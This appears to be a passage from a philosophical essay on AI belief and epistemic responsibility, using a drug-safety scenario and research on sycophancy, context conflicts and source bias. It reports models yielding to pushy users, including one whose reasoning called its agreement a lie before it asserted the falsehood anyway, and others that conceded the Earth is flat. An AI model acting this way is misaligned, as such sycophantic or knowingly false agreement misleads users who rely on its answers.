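The model isn't to blame for leaving the seven reports out of its reasoning. It never had them, it could not have looked for them during training, and nothing in the conversation pointed to them.

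The excuse does not cover everything about the reply. "The drug is safe for the heart" is an unqualified statement about a little-studied drug, and an assistant that understands publication bias had reason to make a weaker claim. If an AI system can be epistemically responsible, it could be at fault for that overconfidence. The doctor could investigate by asking the assistant how far to trust a handful of favourable trials of a new drug. If it explained the risk of publication bias well and then repeated, without qualification, that this drug was safe, it would be failing to apply something it knew. Its developers would also bear considerable responsibility, particularly if their raters had preferred the more confident answer.

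## Limits on counterevidence that come from context

Gaps in an assistant's context are very common, but they are easy to repair if somebody notices them. A doctor can paste a missing report into the conversation, whereas she cannot change what the assistant learned in training. Suppose a pharmacist gives a hospital's assistant all ten trial reports on a drug on Monday and gets a careful answer. When a doctor opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the assistant no longer has the reports unless the hospital's software has stored them. The operator may have put only three of the ten in its database, or told the assistant to rely on approved material. If a conversation grows too long for the context, the software has to drop or summarise the older part. If search is off, the assistant can't look for what is missing.

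The assistant may give the same reply even when the reports are in its context. They may not affect its answer, or it may take them into account and still side with what it learned in training. The doctor could try to tell which had happened by asking what each trial found. An assistant that had weighed the seven reports against its training should be able to describe them and explain why it discounts them. She could also replace the drug's name with an invented one in all ten reports. If the assistant then called the drug dangerous, its training had probably outweighed the reports. If it still called the drug safe, the problem would be how it handled the context.

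### Supplied text against trained knowledge

Researchers have reached very different results on whether models follow their training or a passage that contradicts it. In one experiment, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In another, they adopted the passage's answer about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. The first team had swapped one name for another in an existing text, so the rest of the text still fitted the original name. The second team used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout.

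Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 factual questions, each with a single sentence asserting a wrong answer. When the sentence came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered and were then shown the sentence as a new source that disagreed with them, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The false sentence had less effect on well-known facts. In this second set-up, Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6% of the time on the most obscure third of the questions and 53.8% on the best-known third.

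A sentence followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, so these models may be less gullible than they look. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Most of them evidently still had the trained answer and had repeated the document because that seemed to be the task. Repeating a document is therefore weak evidence of believing it. This is a problem for variant 3, where the assistant may only be passing on what three reports found.

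It is hard to predict how firmly a model would hold a trained view about a new drug. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are harder to persuade about facts that change over time, and that whether a fact changes predicts their resistance better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found that only popularity mattered, but used mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. The first finding suggests a model would be harder to persuade about a new drug, because what people know about its safety changes, but the second suggests it would be easier, because the drug is obscure.

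### A model that would not accept the date

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3, whose training text ended in 2024. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, reports that when he told the model the date, it accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results, but it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the signs that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he did, the model found the same news itself, accepted the date and apologised.

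Gemini had plenty of counterevidence in its context before it could search, but its training outweighed that evidence. Its suspicion was somewhat reasonable, because a user can fake a screenshot and Gemini had no way to check. However, developers always release a model after its training text ends, so a model should expect to see dates later than any in that text. Gemini could presumably have explained this if someone had asked.

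The episode makes a fairly good case for attributing a belief to Gemini. It held to its view of the date through several kinds of challenge, used that view to interpret new material, and gave it up when it got evidence from a source it trusted more. The episode is a weaker example of responding to reasons, because until then Gemini, like someone in an echo chamber, took each piece of counterevidence as further proof of a trick.

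Search results did not always change what a model seemed to believe. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the US Department of War. It gave the right name, but its written reasoning had treated the search results from 2026 as "alternate reality or satire". Asked about the year's most surprising events, it considered whether the user wanted predictions or fiction. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* notes that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer. If the written reasoning reflects what the model believed, it did not believe some of its own correct answers. An assistant could likewise pass on the warning from the seven reports without believing it, and the doctor would find out only if a later answer depended on whether the assistant believed the warning.

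### How firmly a system holds an answer

Two believers can give the same answer and react quite differently to new evidence. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and an observer starts out treating every bias as equally likely. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses might put the chance of heads at 0.5, and so might one who has seen twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, the first observer's estimate rises to 0.6 and the second's only to about 0.51.

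Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the prediction a belief's *content* and the number of observations it is worth its *weight*. To measure weight, they gave language models some evidence about a coin, added *m* new tosses and calculated

w = m × a / S,

where *a* is how much the old proportion of heads still affects the answer and *S* is how much the new proportion affects it. For an ideal observer, *w* equals the number of old tosses. It should make no difference whether the model sees those tosses written out one by one or reads a summary, such as "40 heads and 24 tails".

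Whether the tosses were given as a list or a summary made a large difference. In six models, the researchers picked cases where the list and the summary had led to almost the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses. Four models changed their estimates 1.6 to 2.2 times as much after the summary as after the list, one changed its estimate 2.5 times as much after the list, and one treated them alike. Across nine models with up to 397 billion weights, 64 tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 tosses when listed and 9 to 151 when summarized, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

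Layout also affected whether Llama-3.1-8B used the evidence in its context. When the sixteen new tosses continued the old list instead of starting a new line, the model's prediction of the next toss did not respond to them at all. Seven unfavourable reports at the end of a long file might also have no effect, although coin tosses are a very artificial kind of evidence.

Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that these models keep no count of the evidence behind an answer and have to recover it each time by rereading the text. Three of the models did much better when they first wrote down the number of heads and tails, giving 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also came close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

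Two assistants that tell a doctor "the drug is safe" may therefore hold rather different beliefs, one of which a single further report would overturn. A model that never changes its answer in response to evidence may also be following an instruction rather than holding a firm belief. The researchers told some models to treat a probability as fixed, then asked for the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses. None of those models revised its answer after seeing new tosses. An assistant whose operator has told it to call the drug safe might likewise keep saying so whatever evidence it sees.

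### The same argument under another name

Documents given to a model usually say who wrote them, and this can change how the model judges them. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) draws on a preregistered study in which five chat systems and one automatic evaluator produced 2,976 ratings of short policy arguments on a scale from 0 to 1. Separate requests attributed the same text to different authors. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the corresponding averages were 0.742 and 0.721.

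A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores. Loi thinks the model more likely marked the first argument down because it didn't fit the group, though the study can't rule out other explanations. In an earlier audit, Claude Sonnet 4 also rated a defence of Germany's debt limit lower under a Social Democrat's name because the position seemed out of character. But it raised the score of an argument for reform attributed to a fiscal conservative, reasoning that only serious economic problems would have changed his mind. It treated an unexpected position as a reason for doubt in one case and for trust in the other, without giving a rule for when each applies.

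Loi still allows models to consider sources. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it, but most documents make claims that the reader can't check, so it matters who is speaking and what they stand to lose. For example, a manufacturer that reports heart damage from its own drug deserves more belief than one that reports none. Loi thinks it is a mistake for a model to lower its score for an argument's quality because of doubt about whether the group really wrote it.

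This seems right, so an assistant in variant 3 should consider where its three reports came from. Slocum and colleagues found that the supposed source made no difference when they implanted beliefs through training. Loi's evidence suggests that models can take sources into account when they read a document in context, but not that they do it well. If a model would rate the same trial differently under two names and could give no consistent reason, its rating would be poor evidence of a settled view about the trial.

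### Giving way to pressure

If an assistant drops a claim about a drug just because the user is annoyed, which is not evidence about the drug, the assistant may never have had a settled belief. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model that played a mistaken and very persistent user. It answered each reply with a new one-sentence objection, for up to 25 turns. The model under test was counted as having *collapsed* if it asserted the user's false premise in its own voice, without conditions. One set of 100 questions was based on factual errors and another on stereotypes.

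| Model | Factual errors: collapsed within 5 turns | Factual errors: within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The factual figures include 2 to 8 questions per model on which the model did not initially state the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, though a human agreed with it on 88 of the 100 turns checked. Percentages from different tests are hard to compare because, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out, benchmarks differ in how often the user objects and whether the objection names a wrong answer.

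A model may still state the correct position in its written reasoning after abandoning it in its replies. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect the metal in waiting cars, but on the twelfth turn it agreed that the lights weigh the cars. In its reasoning on that turn, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning, they found the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses of this kind that they analysed.

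Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found much the same in Qwen3-32B. They asked it 700 general-knowledge questions and challenged each answer eight times without offering evidence. When the model first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still reached the right one in 50.7% of cases. With reasoning turned off, the model yielded more often (30.1% versus 12.0%), and its text supported the right answer in only 12.8% of switches. Sometimes the reasoning yields too. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that also process images, the worst performer's reasoning yielded to the user at an average rate of 61.4% after a single challenge.

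If the reasoning holds, the belief may have survived and only the statement changed, as with a suspect who knows he is innocent but confesses to end an interrogation. The concession then doesn't express what the system believes, and it counts only slightly against the original claim's having been a belief. If the reasoning changes sides as soon as the user objects, there is much less to attribute. (The doctor gets a false answer either way, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model.)

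An assistant that never gave way would be no better, since it would also ignore the seven reports. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small models changed their answers in response to unsupported suggestions and to evidence. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers. When the researchers gave it a reference note, it corrected 60.7% of its mistakes. Qwen3-8B distinguished better between the two, abandoning 17.1% of its correct answers and correcting 53.7% of its mistakes. Training models not to yield to unsupported suggestions often made them worse at learning from evidence. On one set of questions, this training cut Llama's yielding by 32.9 percentage points but also cut its corrections by about 50 points.

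Ma and colleagues also found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same network components. A model that changes its answer when it sees a trial report may therefore be doing little more than following whatever it read last.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) asked whether some beliefs are so central that a model would keep them even when it couldn't answer an argument against them. They chose five propositions, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, giving each model 20 challenges in a single conversation and repeating that conversation five times. The challenges appealed to friendship and trust or raised general sceptical doubts, but never offered evidence against the proposition itself.

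Every model gave way under some kind of pressure. DeepSeek Reasoner said that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". Some newer models resisted that sort of appeal but yielded to philosophical arguments. They conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, and then applied the concession to the shape of the Earth. No model then took the obvious option of admitting that it couldn't answer the argument and keeping the belief anyway.

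The test is severe because a single lapse in five runs counted against a model, and suspending judgment counted the same as endorsing the falsehood. Sokol and colleagues also did not put people through the same conversations. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concluded in an earlier abstract that all current models fall short of human-level cognition, but the revised version says only that these five commitments lacked the protection that core beliefs should have.

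The narrower conclusion is better, and it allows for ordinary beliefs. Nobody should hold a view about a new drug as firmly as 2 + 2 = 4, and an assistant would often be right to suspend judgment about the drug. A sceptical argument is also more than mere pressure. But a person who accepted that her arithmetic came from her schooling would hardly start to doubt it, and a model that starts to doubt its arithmetic on similar grounds is responding badly to the argument.

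### Whether an assistant with search ought to use it

In variant 4, a single query would have found the seven reports, and there is a good case that the assistant should have run it. The search would have taken seconds, a wrong answer could harm a patient, and the assistant knew nothing about the drug except what it had read in three reports. The doctor could reasonably expect it to look, just as Jill expected Jackie to read the list on the fridge. Goldberg would presumably call its belief unjustified, and Matheson would say it lacked robust justification.

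However, the duty to search can't be general, because almost any answer could benefit from one more search, and users don't want an assistant to look up simple facts like the capital of France. The operator may also have checked the three reports carefully, while the web contains a lot of unreliable material. Searching could even make an answer worse, given how readily Jeripity Venkata's models followed a single false sentence. On Simion's account, an assistant that failed to search would be like Greg, the detective who missed the evidence, rather than Dave, who resisted it.

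It may also be unclear whether the assistant could have searched. The AI Downside's *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web* (2026) claims that Google's software decides for each question whether Gemini gets its search tool, and doesn't tell the user when the tool is withheld. The claim needs better support, because the site is unsigned and hostile to the industry, and it relies partly on a leaked prompt. But if a product did work that way, a doctor who thought she was in variant 4 could be in variant 3.

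These objections are reasons not to require the assistant to search every time. They give little reason to reject a weaker duty to either search or make clear that it hasn't, which applies when the stakes are high and the evidence is likely to have changed. The assistant could tell the doctor that the three reports it received found no heart damage and that it has not looked for others. Saying this takes almost no effort, brings in no unreliable pages and is possible even with search disabled.

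### Verdicts on variants 1, 3 and 4

In these variants, the believer could be the conversation or the whole deployed system. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* suggests that separate conversations with one model are likely to share many beliefs but can differ on others when they contain different evidence.

In variant 1, the assistant has all ten reports, so missing evidence can't excuse its claim. Removing any praise of the drug from the operator's prompt would help to show whether the belief is the assistant's own. If the assistant still makes the claim without that praise, and the claim shapes its advice, then the belief is its own, no matter how badly it handled the reports.

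Responsibility depends on why the seven reports had no effect. If the assistant changes its answer whenever someone moves them to the top of the file, it is missing reasons more or less at random and fails Fischer and Ravizza's condition of receptivity. That would count against holding it answerable for such claims at all. But if it reliably gets the answer right when it lists the trials first, it has the capacity and failed to use it. Of all the variants, this is the closest to an ordinary case of epistemic fault. The verdict is harsher if the believer is the deployed system, because the prompt that praised the drug is then part of the believer and can't excuse it as outside interference. The people who wrote the prompt are still responsible for the prompt.

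In **variant 3**, the belief belongs to the conversation, provided that the assistant uses the claim in its advice and isn't just summarising. The conversation is not to blame for leaving out seven reports that it never had and could not look up. It may still be at fault for making an unqualified claim, since it could tell that it had only three reports and that someone else had supplied them. The deployed system has the same excuse if it never had the other reports either. But if the pharmacist had supplied all ten on Monday, the deployed system would have had the counterevidence and lost it overnight. Tuesday's conversation would be no more to blame than before, and most of the blame would belong to whoever decided that the software should not keep information between conversations.

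**Variant 4** gives the same answer about ownership. If the assistant can be responsible at all, it is at fault for not searching and not telling the doctor that it hadn't, though this is a milder fault than ignoring reports it had been given. In a single conversation this is one omission, but in the deployed system it may be a habit that other doctors will also encounter and that the hospital can detect and correct. Tools can greatly affect what a system gets right. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in Google's app, where it had tools, and the wrong year in the company's developer studio. Judging the model alone would mean giving both answers the same verdict, even though only the version in the app had an easy way to check the date.
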